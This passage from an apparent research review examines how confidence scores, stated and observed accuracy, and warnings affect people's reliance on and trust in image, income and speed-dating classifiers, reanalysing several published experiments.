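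## What users do when each prediction carries a confidence score

Designers hope that users will follow a classifier more often when its confidence score is high than when it is low, and that they will do this better than people who see only the answers. Researchers have tested this with income predictions, blurred photographs, plants, animals and faces. Scores often change what users choose but have much less effect on how much users say they trust the classifier.

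### Income predictions with a score out of ten

In a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 72 online workers predicted people's incomes from profiles in the 1994 US census. Each profile listed eight attributes, including age, occupation and marital status. Because the workers were not experts, they also saw how many out of ten people with each attribute earned more than $50,000. They first answered alone, then saw some information from the classifier, and then chose between their own answer and the classifier's.

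Half the participants saw a confidence score in the form "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". Zhang and colleagues had checked that the classifier's scores matched how often it was right. Each participant saw eight trials from each of the five confidence bands. One small flaw in the display was that N was the score rounded to the nearest tenth, so anything above 95% appeared as "10 times out of 10", even when the classifier was not certain.

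People switched to the classifier's answer more often as its confidence rose when they could see the scores, but at about the same rate in every confidence band when they couldn't. This interaction between showing scores and confidence band was statistically significant, F(4, 256) = 15.8, p < .001. F compares the size of a pattern with the variation expected by chance, so a value near 1 means no detectable pattern. Zhang and colleagues found no such pattern when they showed feature attributions instead of scores.

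The flat rate without scores is informative too. Even with practice and feedback, those participants did not work out which predictions to doubt.

Showing the score made people switch considerably more when confidence was above 80%. It made little difference between 50% and 80%, although people seemed to switch slightly less below 60%. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), which tested a breast-cancer system, found instead that low scores significantly reduced trust and agreement, while high scores raised trust only slightly. The results may differ because users started out relying on the classifiers to different degrees. Someone who already follows most of a classifier's advice can't follow it much more, so only low scores can have a large effect.

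Half the participants had to decide whether to delegate without seeing the classifier's answer, and they responded to scores in much the same way as those who saw it, with no significant difference between the groups (F(4, 256) = 0.27, p = .90). Because they couldn't see the answers, they can't have accepted confident ones merely because they looked plausible.

Zhang and colleagues also told half the participants that the classifier was not given the person's marital status, the most useful attribute. This made no detectable difference to how often they switched, which was reasonable because leaving out marital status lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about a percentage point.

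The scores made people's trust more appropriate, because people relied more on the predictions that were more likely to be right. But their final answers were no more accurate than those of people who saw no scores.

### Bars, percentages and coloured labels

The income experiment used only one kind of display, but Ingram and colleagues compared three in a 2021 experiment with 74 participants, mostly students. Their classifier was AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. Each participant saw 160 photographs, half of which AlexNet had labelled correctly. Half the photographs were cropped and blurred to make the labels harder to check.

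Each participant used all four versions of the screen, with 40 images per version. One version showed only the label, another added a bar graph of the five most probable labels, and a third added the confidence score as a percentage. The fourth colored the label green, yellow or red for high, medium or low confidence. After each image, participants rated their trust in the classifier on a slider from 0 to 100, then kept the label or replaced it.

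| Display | Average trust | Labels kept | Seconds per image | Participants' favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 44.7 | 46.2% | 16.4 | 7% |
| Bar graph | 45.3 | 47.3% | 19.2 | 50% |
| Percentage | 47.5 | 46.2% | 18.2 | 26% |
| Coloured label | 45.6 | 45.3% | 17.1 | 17% |

Of the participants, 93% preferred a screen with confidence information, and half preferred the bar graph. The bar graph also took the longest to use, nearly three seconds more per image than the label alone, so people were probably reading it. Average trust was highest with the percentage, but it was less than three points above the label alone, and the differences between screens were not statistically significant (p = .18). The share of labels that people kept varied slightly overall, but no two screens differed significantly.

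AlexNet was wrong on half of these images, so average trust of about 45 already roughly matched its accuracy. A higher average would not have shown that trust had become more appropriate.

Ingram and colleagues also tested whether the displays affected trust in correct labels differently from trust in incorrect ones. They found no interaction between the type of display and whether the label was correct, either for trust or for which labels people kept.

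Participants could already tell most right labels from wrong ones on clear photographs by looking at them, so a confidence score had little to add. Trust averaged 72 for right labels and 24 for wrong ones, and participants kept 87% of the right labels and 7% of the wrong ones. A score could have helped more on blurred photographs, where trust averaged 51 for right labels and 36 for wrong ones, and participants kept 60% of the right labels and 31% of the wrong ones. But confidence information did not raise trust on either kind of photograph.

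Ingram and colleagues suggest that people may have struggled to extract the information from these displays, or that the classifier's frequent mistakes may have outweighed any benefit. The bar graph was the clear favourite, but people who used it were no better at telling right labels from wrong ones, so designers have a reason not to choose a display by asking users which they like.

### Plants, animals and ambiguous cases

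AlexNet's labels were more useful to people who couldn't name the picture themselves. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people to identify 32 plants and animals. Participants chose from six labels, then saw the same labels ranked by AlexNet and chose again. About half also saw a probability for each label, shown as a number and a coloured bar.

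Participants chose the right label 36% of the time on their own, 52% when they saw AlexNet's ranking, and 57% when they also saw the probabilities. Yet people who saw probabilities were about as confident in their own answers (58%) as people who did not (56%). Both groups rated the classifier's trustworthiness at 3.5 out of 5 on average.

People who saw the probabilities may simply have followed the classifier more often, as in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, without getting better at telling good labels from bad ones. AlexNet's first label was right on 19 of the 32 images, or 59%. Participants' accuracy with probabilities came close to 59% but didn't exceed it, and the standard deviation between participants fell from 9 points to 5, as it would if more of them were choosing the same labels.

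Subramanian and colleagues report that the gain came largely from plants, which participants knew less about, and that probabilities had no significant effect on accuracy for animals. The averages suggest that this contrast is overstated. Accuracy rose from 46% to 53% for plants and from 59% to 63% for animals. Given the reported spread and group sizes, the rise for animals is about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The statistical model behind the finding of no effect allowed the benefit to vary with a person's knowledge, so its main coefficient describes someone with a knowledge rating of zero, which is below the scale's minimum of one.

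Users' average confidence in their own answers was stable, but probabilities changed which users were more confident. People who said they knew a lot about animals were more confident in their answers when they saw no probabilities, but this relationship disappeared when they saw them. The published coefficients imply that probabilities raised confidence by about 8 percentage points for people who rated their knowledge of animals at 2 out of 6, and lowered it by about 8 points for those who rated it at 6. This was probably an improvement, because people's ratings of their own knowledge had little to do with how often they were right.

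Showing every class probability may have both benefits and drawbacks when the case is ambiguous. *Exploring the impact of classification probabilities on users' trust in ambiguous instances* (Lopes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) describes an online survey that asked people how far they agreed with a machine-learning model's classification, before and after they saw its class probabilities. For ambiguous instances, people agreed more with the model's wrong answers than with its right ones. This surprised Lopes and colleagues, who called for further analysis.

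This result does not prove that probabilities mislead people. An instance can be ambiguous because it looks like something it isn't, such as a harmless mole with a ragged edge. The model and the person may both make the obvious mistake, and the person will then agree with the model whatever probabilities it shows. But probabilities could make matters worse. If the right answer has a probability of 48% and a wrong one has 45%, a user inclined to accept the right answer has a reason to hesitate. Showing that probabilities misled people would require evidence that, after seeing them, people agreed less often with right answers and more often with wrong ones.

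### Better and worse classifiers

The effect of a confidence display can also depend on the classifier behind it. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) reports an experiment in which 135 online workers sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear", "boat" and "oven". Participants answered alone, saw advice from one of three neural networks, then answered again. One network was much less accurate than people, one was about as accurate and one was more accurate. Some participants saw only the network's top category, in green. Others saw all 16 categories in shades of green, darker for higher probability.

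With the best network, people's odds of changing their answer fell 30% with shading, and their odds of a correct final answer rose 14%. With the worst network, shading raised the odds of a change by 56% and lowered the odds of a correct final answer by 23%. If people changed half their answers without shading, a 30% fall in the odds would bring that share to 41%, and a 56% rise would bring it to 61%. With the middle network, shading led people to change their answers more often but did not detectably change their accuracy.

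Shading seems to have made people more selective with the best network. With the worst network, whose scores were also the worst calibrated, it encouraged them to change answers they should often have kept. However, the shaded display showed the network's alternative answers as well as its confidence, so people might have changed to its second choice, which they could not have seen otherwise. The analysis also seems to treat each person's 192 decisions as independent. With only 20 to 24 people per group, this makes the results look more certain than they are, and the 14% gain was only just significant even under this analysis.

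More recent work suggests that users notice when a classifier's confidence doesn't match its performance. In *Are you sure about that?* (Capiola, Harris and colleagues, 2025), people worked with several image classifiers that differed in confidence and accuracy. In most comparisons, people trusted confident but inaccurate classifiers less. They also performed worse with them and took longer to decide. Confidence information can therefore affect how much people say they trust a classifier, at least when they can compare classifiers.

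A confidence display can also direct users' attention. In a 2025 experiment reported in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues gave 130 people 18 seconds to check 15 animal photographs at a time. A green border meant the model's confidence was at least 80%, and a yellow border meant it was lower. Five of the model's 15 labels were wrong, all with yellow borders. With just over a second per photograph, a sensible user would look at the yellow ones first.

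Harris and colleagues varied the kind of mistake. Some participants saw cats and dogs with the wrong label, while others saw squirrels and other small mammals that the model had not learned to classify. The squirrel group rated the model's workings as easier to understand (p = .039) and corrected mistakes faster, but corrected fewer of them. The groups did not differ in how well they thought the model performed or how willing they were to rely on it. Everyone saw borders, so the experiment didn't test whether borders are better than none.

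Face-matching software can report either a decision ("same person") or a score for how similar two faces are. *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) tested both, using a trained system and a set of faces in which only 10% of pairs were mismatches. People were equally accurate with either kind of advice, but with the decision alone they leaned towards answering "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. Although the system was right on every pair, every participant made errors, so some people must have overruled correct advice.

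Some systems combine the answer and the confidence in one number. *The impact of neural network visualizations on user decision making* reports a deepfake experiment at Brno University of Technology in which people judged whether faces were real, with or without a detector's score. The score influenced them strongly, and they did worse when the detector was wrong. But the comparison group had no AI help, so the effect could come from the detector's answer rather than its stated confidence.

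Results from tasks without images are also mixed. Using scripted advice, Fregosi and colleagues found that well-calibrated scores improved accuracy on logic puzzles by 20%. In the question-answering task in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested an AI lie detector and found that people resisted confident judgments that someone was lying, so a high score may not be enough to make people accept an answer they are reluctant to act on.

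### Why the results differ

The income experiment's even sampling made confidence scores vary widely, so they were unusually likely to be useful. In ordinary use, a calibrated classifier that is right 84% of the time has an average confidence of 84%, so most of its scores are fairly high. When nearly every score is "8 or 9 times out of 10", users have little reason to treat one prediction differently from another.

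Differences in confidence scores help users only if higher scores go with higher accuracy, as they did in the income experiment. Ingram and colleagues instead chose images by whether AlexNet's label was right, and balanced average confidence across the four screens. Neither step ensures that right labels had higher scores than wrong ones. If right labels did not score higher, participants were sensible to ignore the scores. The scores were at least partly useful in the plant-and-animal experiment, where 15 of the 19 images whose first label from AlexNet was right had a score above 50%.

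How well users can judge a case themselves also matters. A census profile doesn't reveal a person's income, so the score was often the best clue available, whereas people can recognize a dog in a clear photograph without help. The gain was larger for plants (7 points) than for animals (4 points), which fits this explanation, although the difference is modest. The results for blurred photographs fit it less well, because participants often couldn't tell what was in them and confidence information still made no detectable difference. Feedback may be part of the reason. In the income experiment, it let people learn that high scores deserved more trust. Ingram and colleagues gave no feedback, and their participants earned nothing extra for a right answer.

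Differences in what the researchers measured probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. Zhang and colleagues recorded choices, while Ingram and colleagues asked participants after each image to rate their trust in the classifier over the whole experiment. A score of 30% on one photograph is a good reason to reject that label, but not necessarily a reason to think less of a classifier that reported low confidence. When AlexNet labelled a rowboat "speedboat" in Ingram and colleagues' experiment, most participants replaced the label, but their trust stayed relatively high.

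Other experiments also changed people's choices but not their trust ratings. In the plant-and-animal experiment, probabilities improved people's answers but left the classifier's trustworthiness rating at 3.5. Nizri and colleagues adjusted the displayed probabilities to account for how people misjudge them, and found that decisions followed the model's predictions more closely while answers to "Do you trust the model more?" stayed the same. The difference between choices and ratings can't explain all of Ingram and colleagues' results, because their participants also kept or replaced labels, and confidence information did not make those choices more selective. The two experiments' results conflict on that measure, and the most likely reasons are the quality of AlexNet's scores on the chosen images and the lack of feedback about those scores.

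## Stated accuracy, observed errors and warnings

A confidence score applies to one answer, but users also judge the classifier as a whole. Suppose the company that sells the mole classifier tells the doctor that the classifier got 90% of its test images right. This is its stated accuracy. Over the next few months, laboratory results arrive for 20 of the doctor's patients, and the classifier was right about only 11 of them, an observed accuracy of 55%. When it then labels a new photograph "melanoma, 92%", the doctor has to decide how much weight to give this confidence score and each of the two accuracy figures.

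*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) describes large randomised experiments with lay people on stated and observed accuracy. The researchers recorded how often participants changed their own predictions to match a model's, and how much trust participants reported. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could change depending on what participants later observed.

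### Adding a confidence score

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), 1,224 online workers each made 40 predictions about real speed dates. For each prediction, they read about one dater's background, tastes and ratings of their date, then predicted on their own whether that person would want to meet the date again. They then saw a trained model's prediction with its confidence score and a reminder of the model's stated accuracy, and gave a final answer. They also rated the chance that the model's prediction was right.

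Rechkemmer and Yin varied three things, which gave eight groups:

- The model's confidence scores were all between 50% and 80%, or all between 80% and 100%.
- Its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%.
- Its observed accuracy on the first 20 predictions was 55% (11 right) or 95% (19 right).

After those 20 predictions, participants learned the model's observed accuracy and their own, but they never learned which individual predictions were right. In the second half, every group saw the same 20 answers from the model, 16 of them correct, so the groups can be compared directly.

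In the first half, people who saw high scores thought the model's predictions were more likely to be right. The difference was 7.2 percentage points in the groups whose model was 55% accurate, which is modest given that the midpoints of the two score ranges are 25 points apart. High scores had no clear effect on how often people followed the model and no effect on how much they said they trusted it. In the same groups, raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 90% changed how likely people thought the predictions were to be right by only 2.7 points, but it raised the switch rate by 5.5 points and self-reported trust by 7.7%.

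The next table shows the effects in the second half. Each number is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Measure of trust or reliance | High v. low confidence scores | Stated accuracy, 90% v. 60% | Observed accuracy, 95% v. 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that predictions were right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
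| Agreement rate | No detectable effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switch rate | No detectable effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | No detectable effect | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on people's behavior. It also determined whether stated accuracy mattered, as Yin and colleagues had found earlier. A high stated accuracy made people switch to the model's prediction more often and report more trust only if they then saw the model perform well.

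People who saw a model get 11 or fewer out of 20 predictions right had reason to discount a stated accuracy of 90%, because a model that accurate would do so badly only about 6 times in 100,000. Rechkemmer and Yin's worry that people relied too heavily on a figure from just 20 predictions is more justified for middling results. A model that gets 16 out of 20 right could easily have a true accuracy anywhere from about 56% to 94%, so 20 predictions aren't enough for a user to conclude that it is "an 80% model".

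Rechkemmer and Yin suggest two explanations for why a score would change people's belief in a prediction but not their willingness to follow it, though their experiment does not distinguish between them. One is anchoring. The screen showed a number between 0 and 1 and then asked for another, so people may have adjusted their answer towards the number they had just seen. The other is that people switch only when their belief passes some threshold. If a participant needs to be 75% sure of the prediction before giving up their own answer, going from 65% to 72% makes no difference to their choice.

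### Why the income experiment came out differently

In the 2020 income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people did switch more often as the confidence score rose. The results may differ because each participant in the income experiment saw scores from 50% to 100%, and could treat a 95% differently from a 55%, whereas nobody in the speed-dating experiment saw both high and low scores. Someone whose model always reports between 80% and 100% may learn to treat 82% as a low score. If people in both groups switched on 30% of their model's least confident predictions and 50% of its most confident ones, the groups would have the same average switch rate even though everyone was using the scores.

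The income results give this explanation some support. In that experiment, showing the score made people switch considerably more often when it was above 80% and made little difference when it was below. Rechkemmer and Yin divided their groups at exactly 80%, so if people had reacted to the number itself in the same way in both experiments, the high-score group should have switched clearly more often, but it didn't.

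However, stated accuracy also differed only between participants, and it affected how often they followed the model, so the design can't have hidden every effect of this kind. The difference between the effects of stated accuracy and confidence was also less clear at first than the summary suggests. In the first half, for the groups with the 55% model, the effect on switching was 0.17 for stated accuracy and 0.15 for confidence. Only the effect of stated accuracy was statistically distinguishable from zero, and only barely. The difference became clearer after participants had learned the observed accuracy.

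The experiments differ in other ways that could matter as much. Zhang's participants had well-calibrated scores and got feedback after every trial. Rechkemmer and Yin used four models. On the 40 predictions, only one of them, a neural network, had scores clearly related to whether it was right (correlation 0.64). For the other three the correlation was between 0.18 and 0.28, so most participants would have gained little by following the scores closely. Rechkemmer and Yin's own explanation is that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate, and give the estimate less weight when they have both.

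The difference between varying scores within a person's session and varying them between people is therefore plausibly part of the answer, but this is untested. Rechkemmer and Yin's main analysis compares group averages. A much better test would check whether each participant followed the model more on its more confident predictions.

### Judging a classifier by how often it agrees

Users often don't get to observe a model's accuracy, and the software may not state it. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, suspected that such users judge a model by how often it agrees with them, especially on cases where they feel sure.

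They tested this with scripted predictions about speed dates. A pilot study had identified 20 cases on which people were confident and at least 80% gave the same answer. In the first experiment, 301 participants worked through these cases with a model that matched the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. All three versions were right on 70% of the cases. Participants then judged ten harder cases, on which all three versions gave the same advice.

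People who had seen the model agree with them more often followed it more on the harder cases. The effect on the switch rate between the lowest and highest levels of agreement was 0.49. People relied more on the model that agreed with them most, whether its advice was right or wrong. They also rated it as more accurate, competent and reliable, although it was no more accurate than the others.

Agreement can be a sensible guide, but only for users who are good at the task. If a user is right on a share h of yes-or-no questions and the model on a share m, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on a share

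$$hm + (1-h)(1-m) = (1-h) + (2h-1)m.$$

For a user who is right 90% of the time, each extra percentage point of model accuracy adds 0.8 points of agreement, so how often they agree is a good guide to the model's accuracy. A user who is right half the time would agree equally often with an accurate model and an inaccurate one. Participants in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment got 53.6% of the first 20 predictions right on their own. At that rate, they would agree with a 55% accurate model 50.4% of the time and with a 95% accurate model 53.2% of the time, a difference of about half a prediction in 20.

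The mistakes may also be related, which makes agreement misleading. The majority was right on 14 of Lu and Yin's 20 cases. The model that always agreed with the majority made the same six mistakes, so it could not have corrected any of them. The model that agreed least was right on all six cases that the majority got wrong, and wrong on six others. A person who gave the majority's answers but knew when to defer to that model could have got all 20 right. People trusted this model the least of the three, although it was the most useful as a second opinion.

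In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on 50% or 80% of them. Participants then followed the more accurate model more often, and how often the model had agreed with them no longer had a detectable effect overall. They relied slightly less on the 80% accurate model when it had agreed with them more, though this difference could easily be chance. Lu and Yin's explanation is that people may start to doubt their own judgement when they learn that a model that often disagreed with them was usually right.

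A third experiment suggests that disagreeing with the model on cases people feel sure about reduces their reliance on it if they have agreed with it on other cases they felt sure about, but the experiment detected no such effect when the agreement was on cases they felt unsure about. This result is less certain than the others. The groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, so Lu and Yin dropped about a quarter of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable, which partly undoes the benefit of random assignment.

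### First impressions and serious mistakes

Overall accuracy counts every mistake equally, but users react differently to different mistakes. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each person saw a simulated classifier label 14 images. For some it made no mistakes, while for others it raised one false alarm, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The false alarm was either severe or mild and came first, last or at a random point. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 at the end.

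Average trust was 3.03 when mistakes were severe and 3.27 when they were mild. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. In the military setting, trust was 0.85 points lower after a severe final mistake than with no mistakes, while a mild final mistake had almost no effect. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

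Lower trust after a severe mistake can be appropriate, because the same error rate is more dangerous if the errors are serious. A difference in trust based on the mistake's timing is harder to defend, because one mistake in 14 is the same evidence about a classifier whether it comes first or last, unless the user suspects that the system has begun to fail. Participants rated their trust right after the final image, when a late mistake was still fresh in their minds. The experiment doesn't show whether the loss of trust would have lasted or changed what people did.

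Early mistakes did no more damage to average trust in this study than late ones. Trust averaged 3.11 after an early mistake and 3.01 after a late one, and some participants described changing their minds as the correct labels accumulated. One wrote, "It went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool." Freel and colleagues cite conflicting results from experiments with robots, in which failures at the end of a task did the most harm in one study and severe errors at the start did the most in another. A good first impression doesn't necessarily last either. In the speed-dating experiment, people were first told that the model was 90% accurate, but this did little to raise trust in a model that then got 9 of 20 predictions wrong.

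Freel and colleagues also conclude that late, severe mistakes matter more when the stakes are high, because the comparisons were statistically significant only in the military setting. That evidence is weak. A severe final mistake also lowered trust among the social media moderators, by 0.55 points, and with about 23 people in each of 16 groups, a real drop of that size could miss significance. Their overall analysis found no significant effect of the setting, alone or in combination with severity and timing. When they left out the groups that saw no mistakes, the combined effect of severity and timing also fell short of significance (p = .08).

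### Telling users about a model's limits

If users can't observe enough cases to judge a classifier, a designer might tell them where it fails. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, compared the effect of such a warning with that of the cases people then saw. They showed each of 418 people in Britain images of 15 skin lesions, with output from a trained classifier. The screen included a melanoma score, a "reliability" score for how closely the image resembled the training data, and a saliency map.

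Before starting, one group saw no example predictions. A second group saw examples on which the classifier was confident, a third saw examples on which it was unsure, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and was told that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the classifier's output. Separately, Ventura and colleagues assigned each participant to one of five sets of lesions. The classifier did better on some sets than on others. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates.

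People who had learned about the classifier's limits, such as its trouble with blurred photographs, gave trust ratings about 6 points higher (out of 100) than people who had seen no examples. They also estimated its accuracy to be higher, by a similar margin. The examples themselves may explain much of the difference. People who saw the same mix of examples without the warning rated their trust about 4 points higher than those who saw none, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the warned group. Openness about limits might also have made the system seem more trustworthy, but the experiment can't show that.

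Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had been told. They rely mainly on the gap between each person's ratings and the classifier's actual performance. The set of lesions explained about 31% of the variation in this gap for trust, and the introduction explained a further 3%. But the gap depends on the lesions even if users ignore them. If everybody answered 70% every time, people whose classifier was right on 70% of cases would look perfectly calibrated, while people whose classifier was right on 90% would be off by 20 points. It is fairer to compare the ratings themselves, and the contrast then nearly disappears. The set of lesions explained 6.4% of the variation in trust, and the introduction explained a further 5.4%.

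Ventura and colleagues also found no evidence that people's trust became better matched to the classifier over the 15 cases. This isn't surprising, since participants didn't know the true diagnoses and had to judge the predictions from the display and a short lesson on the signs of melanoma. The researchers also tried to model the match between trust and performance from case to case, but couldn't get reliable estimates, so they could have missed a small improvement.

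### Telling users to be sceptical

Designers can also ask users to be cautious. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested this with 131 people and scripted advice. Some participants sorted abstract shapes into two types, and others decided whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. They first classified 216 images alone, then classified the same images with advice at least a day later. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45% in three successive blocks, and then 90% again.

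All participants were told that the AI was very good but could make mistakes. One group was also told that some of the AI's errors would be obvious to people, and that human intuition was a useful sign of the less obvious ones. This group was advised to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

| Cases where the first answer differed from the advice | Warned group | Other group |
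|---|---|---|
| Switched when the advice was right | 74.4% | 74.0% |
| Switched when the advice was wrong | 34.3% | 34.8% |

The warning made almost no difference to how often people switched. Both groups followed right advice much more often than wrong advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but the warning did not improve it. (Some of these switches may have had nothing to do with the advice, because people can answer the same hard question differently on another day.)

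Peters and Scharlau's main analysis used d′, which measures how well people separate two categories and is zero when they guess. Advice improved the warned group's d′ by 0.85 and the other group's by 0.89. The warned group gained slightly less from correct advice, and any protection against wrong advice was too small to detect. Only one of the four versions of the experiment, the laboratory test with abstract shapes, showed the benefit Peters and Scharlau had expected.

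People's answers got worse when the advice did, and their performance returned to its earlier level when the advice improved. A run of bad advice therefore had no visible effect on how well they used the good advice that followed. The effect on their stated trust is unclear. Peters and Scharlau report a fall in trust that did not reverse in their results and conclusion, but a rise in their abstract. The published regression coefficients, taken at face value, also indicate a rise.

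This fits the reanalysis by Guo, Wu and colleagues, in which people lost most by following advice on the wrong questions. A general warning does not address that problem. Timing may also matter. Peters and Scharlau contrast their result with a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues, in which a disclaimer about a language model stayed on screen throughout and did reduce overreliance.

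## When the displayed confidence is wrong

A classifier's confidence scores can be too high or too low (poor calibration), or they can fail to separate right answers from wrong ones (poor discrimination). Researchers who study "miscalibrated" confidence have often changed discrimination instead, or both together, so their results can't be attributed to calibration without first checking what each study changed.

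### Scores that are ten points too high or too low

An online experiment first reported in 2024 comes closest to testing calibration alone. Its 126 participants identified whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered alone, then saw a scripted AI's answer and its confidence, shown as a percentage and a pointer on a coloured bar, and answered again. The AI was right on 70% of the photographs for all participants, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third, with individual scores up to 15 points above or below the average. People working without AI got 65.1% of the photographs right, slightly fewer than the AI.

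People's accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points with the AI whose average confidence matched its accuracy, but by only 6.5 points with the underconfident AI and 7.2 points with the overconfident one. Confidence scores that were off by ten points therefore reduced this benefit by 40 to 45%, although the AI was equally accurate in all three groups.

People seem to have taken the scores at face value. Someone who is right about 65% of the time has reason to keep their own answer when the AI reports 60% confidence, and to switch when it reports 80%. Misuse means switching to a wrong answer, and disuse means failing to switch to a right one. Overconfidence significantly increased misuse, and underconfidence significantly increased disuse. The disuse rate with the overconfident AI (73.2%) and the misuse rate with the underconfident AI (29.6%) were almost the same as with a well-calibrated AI in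 a second experiment, so each fault mainly affected one kind of mistake.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. If that happened with the city photographs, an overconfident AI would also have made people surer of their own answers, which might have limited the misuse. An AI's exaggerated confidence can sometimes help, as it did in an experiment described in Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*.

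Most participants who saw miscalibrated confidence scores did not notice the problem. After ten practice photographs, participants said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 28.6% of those with the underconfident AI and 26.2% of those with the overconfident AI chose correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Trust in the AI's predictions was about the same in all three groups, at 5.0, 5.2 and 5.2 out of 7.

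This isn't surprising, because participants got no feedback and could only compare the AI's answers with their own. Even feedback on ten photographs wouldn't have been enough, since an AI that gets 7 out of 10 right could easily have a true accuracy of 60% or 80%. Suppose an AI reports 80% confidence on average but is right only 70% of the time. A user would need to check about 140 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A doctor who gets 20 laboratory results every three months would need 21 months to see that many, assuming nobody updated the classifier during that time.

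One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers called the AI well calibrated if its *average* confidence matched its accuracy. This is a looser standard than requiring answers at each confidence level to be right that often, and an AI could meet it even if its 85% answers were right no more often than its 55% answers. But if the scores in the three groups differed only by a constant, they all carried the same information, and a user who knew about the error could have corrected it by adding or subtracting ten points.

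### Telling users that the scores are wrong

The obvious remedy is to tell users when the displayed confidence is wrong. In the second experiment, another 126 people did the same task, but before the practice photographs they read a statement that the AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, with an explanation of the term. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box confirming that they understood. They were also told after each practice photograph whether their answer was right, and at the end how accurate they and the AI had been.

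About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI then identified the problem correctly. The researchers describe this as helping users to detect miscalibration, but that is generous because participants had just read the answer. More striking, about a quarter still gave a different answer.

| AI's average confidence | Accuracy gain without the warning and feedback | Accuracy gain with them | Misuse with them | Disuse with them |
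|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points | 32.1% | 80.3% |
| 70% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points | 29.1% | 72.7% |
| 80% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points | 31.6% | 80.4% |

None of the improvements in accuracy was distinguishable from chance. The warning and feedback reduced misuse of the overconfident AI but increased disuse from 73.2% to 80.4%.

The disuse rate of 80% must include photographs on which people already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change, so it can't mean that people rejected four fifths of the correct advice they needed. People who start with 65% of their answers right have 35% wrong. If the well-calibrated group had corrected only 27% of those wrong answers, its accuracy would have risen by at most 9.5 points, but it rose by 12.5.

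On this reading, the warning helped little because it reduced people's good changes almost as much as their bad ones. The AI was right on 21 of the 30 test photographs. Without a warning, people with the overconfident AI corrected 5.6 of their answers on average, and their net gain implies that they gave up about 3.5 right answers. With the warning and feedback, they gave up only 1.7 right answers but also made only 4.1 corrections, so their net gain was only about 0.3 answers higher.

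People who knew that the scores were wrong also trusted the AI's *predictions* less than people with the well-calibrated AI did. It was reasonable for them to distrust the scores, but not to trust the predictions less than the other group did, because the predictions were equally accurate. Trust in the scores correlated closely with trust in the predictions (0.65).

The wording of the warning may have made this worse. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Anyone who subtracted 20 points from an average score of 80% would conclude that the AI was right 60% of the time, worse than they could do alone. But this can't explain the underconfident group, whose warning described an AI that claims 70% confidence but is right 90% of the time. That should have encouraged people to rely on the AI more, but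 they didn't. They seem to have taken "unconfident" as a criticism of the AI rather than a reason to adjust its scores upwards. The researchers suggest that people judge an AI's confidence as they would a colleague's, seeing too much confidence as arrogance and too little as a lack of skill.

These comparisons are weaker than those within each experiment, because people who saw the warning and people who didn't were in separate experiments. The second experiment also changed several things at once, so the statement might have worked differently without the feedback. Still, correcting the scores before anyone sees them looks much more promising than asking users to correct them. Temperature scaling can often remove an error of this size, and the researchers consider better calibration the fundamental solution.

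### When single answers are called miscalibrated

A logic-puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues with 184 participants appears to show a much larger effect of calibration. Half of the scripted advice on the 20 puzzles was right, and each piece of advice said whether the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with "calibrated" confidence and by 2 points on those with "miscalibrated" confidence.

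Fregosi and colleagues applied these terms to single answers. They called an answer calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Of the answers to the 20 puzzles, eight were calibrated, seven were miscalibrated, and five had medium confidence.

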